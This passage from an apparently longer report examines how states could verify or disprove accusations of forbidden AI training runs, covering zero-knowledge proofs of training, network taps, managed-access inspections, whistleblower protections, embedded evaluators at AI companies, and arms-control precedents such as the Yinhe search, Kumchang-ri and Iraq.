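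The program that produces the proofs has had no such formal checking. An error in it could leak the weights or make an honest proof fail, but it would not help a state lie, because the checking program would still reject a false proof. The accused state should write or inspect the proof-producing program itself and leave the checking program to the verification body.

Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". No laboratory, including Anthropic, plans to use FlashProve yet, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

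### A design for large training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs of full-scale training seem impractical only because of how earlier systems produce them. Those systems try to prove the entire calculation. They also convert the model's rounded numbers to exact ones first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

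The new design covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Before pre-training starts, the state writes a training specification that precisely describes one training step, including the layers and their sizes, the number formats, how the chips share the work and the random seed. The state keeps the specification private but publishes a fingerprint computed from the specification, the data, the starting weights and any promises about the run, such as a maximum number of operations.

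During training, the chips fingerprint six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. Network taps between the servers independently fingerprint the traffic. Without the taps, a state could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for training that never took place, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out.

The body can then challenge any step. The state loads the weights it stored for that step, repeats the step on its own chips and passes the results to a proof program. The program first checks that the results match the fingerprints from the original run. It then recalculates a random sample of the results, following the chips' own rounding rules. If 1% of the numbers in a table were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss all the wrong ones about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Sampling makes the proof of one step around 100,000 times smaller than a proof of all its arithmetic.

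The specification fixes the number of operations in a step, so each proof can carry a running total:

**total so far = previous total + operations in this step, which must not exceed the promised maximum**

A state that wants to exceed the limit has to misstate the size of the model, the amount of data or the number of steps. If the model is larger than declared, its weights won't match the committed fingerprint. If the state runs extra training steps, the taps will record more rounds of traffic than it declared.

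Extra data takes a few more checks to find. If a state trained on twice the declared amount, half of the steps would use examples missing from the commitment, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of hitting one. If it declared 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations but used 1.1 × 10²⁴ by adding data, the same formula shows that 23 checks would have a 99% chance of exposing it. This is far more precise than compute accounting, where those two figures are hard to distinguish.

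Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues worked out the costs for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with about 38 times as much compute as the MIRI limit allows. Proving one complete training step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost around $14,000. A thorough set of challenges would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. If the body needed to check only the number of operations, $15,000 to $25,000 might be enough.

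The larger added expense is in the training itself, which would cost 2% to 10% more. Most of the increase comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that the state can repeat a challenged step exactly.

### What exists so far

Most of these numbers are estimates. The group tested the fixed order of addition on real chips, but it has not built the complete system:

| Part of the design | State of the work |
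|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable training | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s: 1.6% to 8.2% slower |
| Fingerprints of intermediate results | Overhead of 1.6% to 3.3% with simple code; the target of 0.5% to 1.5% is an estimate |
| Taps matched to the training record | Planned; the method for matching them is still an open problem |
| Proofs of the chips' own arithmetic | Planned; speed and cost are estimates |

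The proving-time estimate assumes that one chip can handle about a million equations a second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues admit may be optimistic. They expect a proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They think specially designed chips would take six to ten years to reach data centres, a more pessimistic forecast than Petrie and Aarne's.

The paper lists 13 open problems. The one it calls riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has done. Backpropagation is the stage of training that works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. The paper proposes trying the proof first on a model with a million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. If that fails for some fundamental reason, the whole method would have to be redesigned, so the title's claim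 that it is "possible" is still a prediction.

Matching the network traffic to the training record is also an unsolved problem. The software that moves data between chips splits it in ways that depend on its settings, and some of the traffic is partial sums. The body needs a fixed rule for which bytes belong to which results. The taps also miss traffic between chips in the same server.

Repeatable training gets harder at full scale. The slowdown from making training repeatable grew from 1.6% to 8.2% as the training texts grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. Large runs often split each layer among the chips in a server, and the best repeatable method the group found for combining the chips' results cuts the speed of the connection between chips by 64%. The group proposes to write new software for this.

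An honest state also has to worry about chips that make errors without reporting them, because a single such error looks the same as deliberate tampering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean about 290 to 2,900 errors over the 28.8 million chip-hours of the running example. Most would fall outside the sampled steps, but the agreement would have to give the state a chance to explain any that fell within them.

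The design doesn't yet cover much of present-day training, including reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and models like DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their weights for each token. The proof program also can't read ordinary training code, so someone has to build a converter from that code to a specification. A faulty converter could make an honest state's proofs fail, but it would not let a cheating state pass.

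Storage would be a problem for a state accused months after the run. The group's plan keeps the weights from only the latest 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. To answer a challenge about an earlier step, the state would have to keep weights from far more steps, or save enough information to repeat the training from an older checkpoint.

### The run that no proof mentions

Even if engineers solved all of these problems and proofs required no extra computation, the forbidden fifty-first job would stay hidden, just as it does when experts re-run the other fifty. A proof covers only the computation that the state puts into it, not what the same chips did an hour later or what other chips were doing at the time.

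The state could prove the total of its declared work without revealing the size of any job. It would commit to the number of operations in each job, then prove that no job exceeded 10²⁴ operations and that the total was, say, 3.9 × 10²⁵. The body could then compare that total with the cluster's capacity. But even though the total is exact, the capacity is still an estimate, and an error of one percentage point in utilisation is enough to hide a forbidden run. To reduce that error, the body needs to know how many hours the chips worked, which it could learn from signed chip logs if it trusts the hardware.

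Network taps could reveal undeclared work on older chips. A forbidden run needs many servers that exchange data. With taps on every cable between them, the state would have to match each batch of traffic to a job it had proved, and a secret run would leave batches the state could not explain. This would take many more taps than Cankaya's plan, which puts them at the edge of a data centre. A power meter would be a cheaper way to check servers that the state says were switched off.

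None of this evidence covers a secret data centre. To find one, the body still depends on chip sales records, foreign intelligence and people on the ground.

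## Inspectors, interviews and limited access to sites

A state falsely accused of having a secret data centre has no logs or readings from it to offer, but if the accuser names an address, inspectors can visit. If they find an ordinary warehouse with no AI chips, the state has answered most of the charge. It has also revealed very little, because a building without AI chips has no weights or training code to protect.

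A building's power supply also limits how much computing could have been done there in the past, and a state can remove chips much faster than a large power supply. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and it needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts once its share of the server and cooling is included. A warehouse with a 50-kilowatt power connection could run about 33 of them, which would take about 2.4 years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would have to look for generators and a second cable to rule out extra power.

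Visits are harder to arrange when the building holds other secrets. If the accuser names a weapons laboratory, the accused state cannot let foreign inspectors move freely through it, even if nobody has ever trained an AI model there.

### Managed access step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, lets any member request a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Dorn and Scott, 1995) recounts that in the mid-1980s many negotiators wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere". The United States had proposed the idea but backed away after considering the risks to its own security. The compromise was managed access, in which the accused state must let inspectors in but may shield whatever is unrelated to the accusation.

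The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the steps for inspecting an accused state. The accuser explains which rule it thinks the other state has broken and gives the site's location, if possible to the nearest second of latitude and longitude, or about 30 metres. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. Requiring a precise location would also help a state accused of secret AI training, because a rival could not demand access to a whole province.

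The accuser also draws a perimeter around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. If the accused state objects, it proposes another line, which must enclose the whole area inside the accuser's. If they still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the accused state's line stands, but that state must give access to the area inside the original one. At a data centre, the perimeter should include the substation, generators and cooling plant, so that inspectors can estimate how much computing the building could support. The inspectors could not tell from this equipment whether the chips inside were sharing a training run with chips elsewhere over a fibre cable.

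Vehicles leaving the site are monitored during these negotiations. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the accused state must start recording them. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they photograph the traffic and can check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or their private cars. That exemption would be a serious gap at a data centre, because someone could carry out the finished weights on a drive in their pocket. One large lorry could also remove the 480 H100s needed for a forbidden run in the 60-day example, which fill 60 servers weighing about eight tonnes in total. The MIRI draft would let officials inspect any person or vehicle leaving the site.

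Site staff then give the inspectors a map and point out what is sensitive. The inspectors write a plan that starts with the least intrusive checks. The accused state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, so five days may pass between the first notice and their entry. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the accused state agrees to more.

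Chemical weapons can leave traces that survive a clean-up, but a data centre's staff could wipe its drives and remove its servers within hours. An innocent state should therefore admit inspectors as early as it can. If they find nothing, a longer delay makes it easier for the accuser to argue that the evidence was removed before they arrived.

Inside the site, the Convention lists measures the accused state may take to protect its secrets. Most have an equivalent at a data centre:

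| At a chemical site | At a data centre |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Remove papers and wipe whiteboards |
| Cover sensitive equipment, including computers | Cover screens and labels, but leave every rack visible enough to count |
| Log off computers | Lock the screens, but leave the machines running |
| Test samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals | Ask each chip only whether its key is on the verification body's register |
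| Let inspectors choose a number of buildings or rooms at random | Let them choose racks as well |
| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors | Send one inspector into a classified hall |

A chemical plant can cover its computers and log them off without hiding much from inspectors, because the evidence is in the tanks and pipes. A data centre that did the same would hide the main evidence, which is in the computers. The state also has to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has shielded is innocent, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. That may be enough to show that a suspected secret data centre is a machine shop. At a known data centre, inspectors in the doorway would see only racks, and they would need logs or network taps to learn what the chips had been doing.

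Inspecting rooms at random works best when the forbidden equipment is spread over many of them. Suppose a site has 50 rooms and the inspectors choose ten. If the equipment is in five rooms, they have a 69% chance of finding some of it. But with four servers to a rack, 480 chips take up only 15 racks, which could all fit in one room. The inspectors would then have a 20% chance of finding them, and would have to inspect 48 rooms to have at least a 95% chance. An innocent state would therefore do better to let inspectors look briefly into every room than to let them search ten thoroughly.

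Afterwards, the inspectors report the facts they found and how much access and cooperation they received, so a state that gave access has a record of it. The state sees a draft within 20 days and can ask the inspectorate to withhold confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons, but the inspectorate decides whether to do so.

The procedure is largely untested in practice. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years after the Convention took effect in 1997.

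### Who can start an inspection

Scher and colleagues modelled the MIRI draft's challenge inspections on the Convention's, but changed several of the rules:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it | Needs credible information and the consensus of the council |
| Time allowed before access | Up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country | 24 hours after the council's decision |
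| Inspectors | No citizens of the accuser or the accused | People whom both states have approved |
| Yearly limit for each state | None | 20, unless the council changes it |

The Convention's council has 41 members, so an accused state would need 31 votes to stop an inspection. An innocent state can expect to be inspected whenever a rival insists, even on weak grounds. Dorn and Scott point out that Iraq could in theory have demanded an inspection of the Pentagon, if both countries had been members. But a clean result is more convincing because the accused state can hardly ever prevent the visit.

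The MIRI draft's council would start with only two members, the United States and China. Unless the agreement bars an accused member from voting, each could block any inspection of itself. If China were innocent but vetoed an inspection to protect a weapons laboratory, it would look guilty. If China agreed to the inspection, it would still have known about the request before the 24 hours began, and Washington could say that China had emptied the building during the debate.

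Consensus also lets the accuser block an inspection that might clear the accused. If the United States accused China and China asked for an official visit to the named site, Washington could withhold its consent and leave the suspicion unresolved. The rule protects every other country against an accusation by one of the two powers, but not against one they both support. An accused state should be able to demand an inspection of itself without anyone's approval.

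If both sides approve the inspectors, an innocent state can reject people it suspects of spying, and the accuser will find it harder to dismiss the findings of a team it accepted. The two sides would have to agree on names in advance, since a government could otherwise spend the 24 hours rejecting candidates. The Convention instead excludes citizens of both states but lets the accuser send an observer. The observer can make recommendations to the team and sees whatever the accused state permits.

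The accused state's secrets are most at risk after the visit. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the verification body must give everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. If one of them is the accuser, a secret in the inspectors' notes may reach it. Under the Convention, by contrast, the detailed findings stay with the inspectorate.

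### Three, seven or twenty

The yearly limit of 20 raises the same problem as the 1963 dispute in which Moscow offered three inspections and Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so agreeing on five inspections would not have settled the dispute.

Neither three nor seven inspections would have been enough on their own to clear an innocent Soviet Union. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year. If one of them were a secret test, three inspections chosen at random would have had a 6% chance of reaching the test site, and seven a 14% chance. Better seismographs would have helped more than four extra inspections, because they would have left fewer tremors to explain.

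Even if inspections show that a state has no secret data centre at a particular address, they can't rule out one elsewhere unless chip sales records and intelligence first narrow the search to a few places. A hundred H100s could complete a prohibited training run in about 290 days, and they need only about as much electricity as a supermarket. If a country had 200 suspicious buildings with that much power, inspecting 20 a year would take ten years, and a cheating state could move its chips in the meantime.

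An annual limit on inspections protects an innocent state from endless visits, but it can also leave the state under suspicion. If the limit is 20 and inspectors find nothing at 20 sites, the accuser can name a twenty-first, and the state must wait until the next year to have it inspected. Counting only the inspections that other states demand would avoid this, because the accused state could then invite inspectors to the extra site right away.

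### A device that shows only pass or fail

The warhead-checking systems CIVET and TRIS each use an information barrier, a box that encloses the detector and a small computer. The full readings could reveal how the warhead works, so the box shows only a green or a red light. TRIS compares the radiation from the inspected warhead with a recording from one that both sides accept as genuine. Its reliability therefore depends on that recording, as it does for the monitor that learns from a reference recording of permitted work.

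Each side has reason to fear that the other has rigged the box. The host worries that a hidden memory or transmitter would carry the measurements abroad, while the inspectors worry that a hidden switch would turn the light green for an empty container. If either side examines the box alone, the other will wonder whether it tampered with the box.

One remedy is to build several identical copies from simple parts and choose one at random for the measurement. The inspectors take the others apart, but they cannot examine the one used because it may still hold secrets. If the host rigged one of ten copies, the inspectors would have a nine-in-ten chance of dismantling it and finding the switch. If it rigged two or more, they would be certain to dismantle at least one.

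For a classified hall that might contain AI chips, the box could be a power meter that shows a red light if the hall ever draws more than a set amount of power, and a green light otherwise. The meter would not reveal when the laboratory ran its experiments or for how long. A green light would be good evidence that no large cluster was running there while the meter was connected.

An innocent state could get a red light, since a particle accelerator can draw as much power as a cluster. The state would then struggle to clear itself, because the box hides the readings that might explain the alarm. The agreement would need to specify what happens after a red light. For example, the state might allow a second box that checks for the repeating pattern of training and, if that failed to clear it, a brief visit by one inspector. Each stage would reveal a little more than the last.

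### Interviews and whistleblowers

Three of the six kinds of verification that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people, who can remember things that no device recorded. These three are interviews with staff, protected channels for whistleblowers, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They need little new technology, so states could use them sooner than most of the others. But their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people are involved in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

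An interviewer can ask engineers separately what they worked on during the 60 days in question, and compare their answers with each other and with the committed logs. Guilty staff would have to agree on a false account of those two months and keep to it. Honest staff also misremember dates, so the interviewer should expect small contradictions. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detectors might help one day, but warn that governments could abuse them.

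Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or work in related fields. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview. The two countries could also place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for interviewers to reach a large share of them.

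Having a government official sit in on an engineer's interview protects unrelated secrets, but it also weakens the evidence that an innocent state can offer. With the official in the room, the engineer would deny a violation whether or not one had occurred. The denial would carry more weight if the interview were supervised by a neutral chair who could stop questions about military work but would not report the answers to the engineer's employer.

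The draft also protects people who report violations without being asked. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, along with family members at risk. Punishing them would violate the agreement, secrecy contracts cannot bind them, and other members must offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues included these rules partly because the nuclear inspection system has no such protection. They also consider paying whistleblowers, but note that governments may see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

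If these protections work, an accused state can point out that nobody has come forward. How much this silence is worth depends on the number of people who would know about a violation, *n*, and the chance that each would report it, *p*:

**chance that everyone stays silent = (1 − p)ⁿ**

| People who would know | Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 36% |
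| 200 | 82% | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | Practically zero |

DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 199 authors, so the middle row is a reasonable guess for a run of that size using new methods. Suppose the verification body thought guilt and innocence equally likely, and each of 200 people had a 1 in 100 chance of reporting a violation if there was one. If nobody reported one, the probability of guilt would fall from 50% to about 12%. A small team repeating a published method might have only 20 people, and the absence of reports from them would be very weak evidence of innocence.

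The formula also assumes that people decide independently. A government that threatens whistleblowers' families makes everyone less likely to speak, and a group of 500 may then be no more likely to include a whistleblower than a group of 20. If an innocent state has a record of jailing its critics, its employees' silence is therefore weak evidence of its innocence. The state could strengthen that evidence by showing that staff have used the reporting channel to disclose small breaches, such as an unregistered rack of chips, and kept their jobs.

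Whistleblowers can also be wrong, or invent a story to obtain asylum. If one in 1,000 of those 5,000 researchers made a false report each year, a state that employed them all would face five false accusations. Investigating each at a different site would use up a quarter of its 20 inspections.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest working parallel began this autumn, when two American AI companies admitted outside evaluators to their offices. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received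 company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Readers have to take much of the first results on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

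The evaluators could also disagree with their host in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An accused state would benefit from such independence, because a favourable finding is more convincing from an inspector who has published unfavourable ones.

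OpenAI's terms are tighter. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit with access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but the non-profit can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

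Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot that places a team of six at OpenAI. The pilot's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), address two problems that treaty inspectors would also face. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can say so.

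Critics doubt that this is enough. Apollo must inform OpenAI of any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, and none of the four groups can read staff's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen access over time.

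By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing about what they had agreed. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). A willing host and a friendly evaluator disagreed over the scope of a visit within three weeks, so two rival governments would need to define an inspection's scope room by room and file by file. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating disputes.

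### From a company to a rival state

These companies invited their evaluators and can choose others next year. They could lose customers or a technical lead if information leaked, but they could sue whoever was responsible. An accused state would be admitting people whom a rival had helped to choose. A leak could weaken its defences in a war, and no court could undo that damage. The state would probably offer less access than OpenAI does, although its accuser would want more than METR has at Anthropic.

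The evaluators also have an easier task. They assess models and safeguards that the company shows them, and nobody has asked them to establish that it has no other data centre. Six people based in San Francisco could not establish that from internal documents, however many they read. They would need the power to visit other buildings and a list of chips from a source other than the company.

The publication rules would transfer more easily. An accused state could show inspectors its secrets, redact them from the public report, and let the inspectors say whether the redacted evidence supported their conclusion. A small panel could read the full report, as OpenAI's board committee will. The MIRI draft would have to change to permit this, because it would require any panel within the verification body to share its files with the United States and China.

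## How accused states have fared in past arms control disputes

No state has yet had to answer an accusation of prohibited AI training. The closest precedents are cases in which states were accused of hiding weapons. In two of the five cases below, the accuser could identify a particular ship or tunnel. In two others, the accused state had to account for weapons it said it had already destroyed. The last case concerned a missile's range.

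### The Yinhe, 1993

In the summer of 1993, US intelligence agencies concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for mustard gas (thiodiglycol) and nerve gas (thionyl chloride) to Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993) quotes one official who spoke of "tens of tons" for Iran's chemical weapons plants. China investigated and said the chemicals were not on board. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, and the standoff lasted 24 days, according to the Clinton Library's summary of its files.

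As far as anyone has shown, China had no secret cargo to protect. It objected to letting a foreign navy demand a search of a Chinese ship over a tip that the navy would not explain. Saudi Arabia then offered to act as a neutral third party, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* (1993). Chinese and Saudi officials would search the ship in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts advising them.

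John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, described the search in an interview excerpted in van Heijst's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018). The Americans went straight to the container they suspected and found toys and ballpoint pens. The searchers then went through the rest of the cargo. The ship carried 628 containers, and some held chemicals, but apparently not those named in the accusation, according to the Roanoke Times. China could offer something close to a complete declaration because a ship has a fixed number of containers and inspectors can open every one.

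The State Department admitted that the search had found no trace of the two chemicals, but it did not apologise. Some officials privately insisted that the chemicals had been on the ship when it left China and that someone had secretly unloaded or dumped them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. By 1997 the official explanation had changed. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, told a U.S. Senate hearing that the United States had known of a plan to load the chemicals and had assumed they were on board. He still thought the original information was correct. Tkacik said the analysts never worked out whether China had set them up or the container had missed the ship.

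The search established what was on the ship when it reached Dammam, but Washington remained suspicious about what had happened before then. To answer those suspicions, China would have needed a trustworthy record of every stop the ship had made. A state that opened a suspected data centre to inspectors might get the same response, because the accuser could say that the chips had been there a month earlier.

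China demanded a public apology and $13 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. China also argued that if American intelligence was wrong about the Yinhe, it could be wrong about China's alleged sale of missile parts to Pakistan. Einhorn remained confident in 1997 that China had made that sale. A false accusation can thus help a state dismiss a true one, which gives accusers a reason to check their evidence first.

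### Kumchang-ri, 1998–99

In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme. The United States had begun to suspect a site at Kumchang-ri in 1989, when satellite pictures showed tunnels and pipelines there. Suspicion grew when analysts learned that the army construction unit that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex was also working at the site, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. The volume of soil dug out of the mountain suggested a space large enough for a reactor.

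Newspapers took up the story in August 1998. The Pentagon denied one prominent report, but most of the press ignored the denial, according to the Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction*. *Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that a South Korean opposition politician said North Korea would soon be able to make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

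North Korea first said that the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans see them. By March 1999 its negotiator said that the site served "sensitive national security purposes" unrelated to nuclear activities, according to the Nautilus Institute. That month the U.S. and North Korean governments (1999) announced that, in return for U.S. support for a project to grow more potatoes, North Korea would provide "satisfactory access" to the site, with further visits to remove concerns about its future use.

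According to the Arms Control Association, the US government maintained that its food aid was unrelated to the inspection, but officials speaking anonymously linked the two. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reported that the United States announced another 400,000 tons of food on 17 May, the day before the American team arrived.

The United States, which had made the accusation, also judged the evidence. Fourteen Americans spent three days at the North Korean site, according to the State Department report reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex, crossing it several times at their own pace. They found unfinished tunnels, mostly bare rock, and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The United States concluded that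 the site contained no reactor and no plant for extracting plutonium, and that its size and layout made it unsuitable for a reactor. With substantial changes, however, it could support such a facility in the future, according to FAS. A second team found nothing new in May 2000, according to the State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

This is the clearest acquittal of the five, but a narrow one. Nobody outside North Korea learned what the tunnels were for, and NTI still lists the site's status as unknown. Finding them empty also didn't show whether North Korea was complying elsewhere. North Korea told the truth about having no reactor at Kumchang-ri, but it cheated at other places. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) includes the Agreed Framework among the promises that North Korea broke between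 1992 and 2009.

### South Africa's dismantled weapons

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and took them apart before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then had to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. No government had formally accused South Africa, but many suspected it would keep some weapons material back. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete.

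In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had built six nuclear weapons. Inspectors had been visiting for more than a year by then, but the government had not told them about the weapons. It had also destroyed the blueprints, partly to keep them from anyone who might want to build a bomb. South Africa now had to show that it had ended a programme it had concealed, without the programme's main technical papers.

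It still had the daily operating records of the plant that had enriched the uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant does not make any more of it. It only separates the uranium into a richer product and a poorer waste, so the amounts have to balance:

**uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses**

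The inspectors first found an apparent gap in this balance. They used the plant's records to reconstruct what it could have produced over the years, then compared the result with what South Africa had declared. They also had records of the uranium returned from the dismantled weapons. In September 1993, the agency reported that the amounts were consistent and that it had found no sign of remaining weapons or parts.

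The balance resembles compute accounting, but a hidden weapon would have been easier to detect than a forbidden training run. Each weapon contained roughly 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so one more hidden weapon would have held about a sixth as much as the other six combined. In the 60-day example, a forbidden training run is only 2.4% of total compute. The agency could also measure the waste itself, independently of written records.

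South Africa supported the records by giving inspectors unusually wide access. They could go anywhere they reasonably asked, including former weapons buildings, and interview people who had worked on the programme. Inspectors also watched South Africa fill in the two shafts it had drilled for nuclear tests. The agency added weapons specialists to its team because ordinary inspectors might not have recognised what they saw.

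The agency concluded that everything it could check was consistent with South Africa's account, but it did not claim to have proved that no hidden material existed. Other governments accepted this conclusion at a time when apartheid was ending and almost all of them wanted the country inside the treaty.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and to destroy them under international supervision, which put the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq declared some of these weapons, but that summer it secretly destroyed many of the rest, with no inspectors present and without keeping full records. It told the UN about the destroyed missiles and chemical weapons in 1992. It denied having had a biological weapons programme until 1995, and admitted how far that programme had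 gone only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

Iraq had got rid of the evidence along with the weapons. To show that nothing was left, it had to complete a sum:

**what might remain = produced + imported − used − destroyed**

An error in any of these quantities changes the amount left unaccounted for, just as an error in utilisation can make computation appear to be missing. Missiles were the easiest to account for, because they leave metal behind. Inspectors eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, partly by digging up and identifying the remains.

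Iraq found it much harder to prove that it had destroyed its anthrax. It said it had made about 8,500 litres and had poured it away in 1991 after treating it with chemicals. Inspectors could test the soil for traces years later, but the traces could not show whether Iraq had poured out 8,500 litres or half that much. They also doubted the production figure, because Iraq had imported enough bacterial nutrients to make considerably more. In early 2003, Iraq offered more soil tests and the names of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, thought interviews with them might help, but Iraq's offer came very late.

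Honest records could also make an accused state look worse. In 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi air force document listing the chemical bombs used in the war with Iran, and Iraqi officials took it from her. Iraq handed it over in 2002. It showed that the air force had dropped 13,000 bombs between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared 19,500 used up. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The discrepancy may have been only bad wartime bookkeeping, but Iraq had no better document to explain it.

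Iraq also kept obstructing inspectors after it had ended its programmes. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame what they call the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that reassures a rival also exposes weak points to it. Drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, they argue that no level of access could have reassured Iraq's rivals without exposing its weak points.

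The defences that Iraq feared exposing were mainly those around Saddam himself. The United States was supporting opponents who were trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had good reason to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Inspectors also needed to question the staff of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but the same staff protected Saddam. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

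Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested the other explanation. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes meant to punish Iraq for blocking inspections. Koch and colleagues judge the strikes counterproductive. No UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq for nearly four years afterwards.

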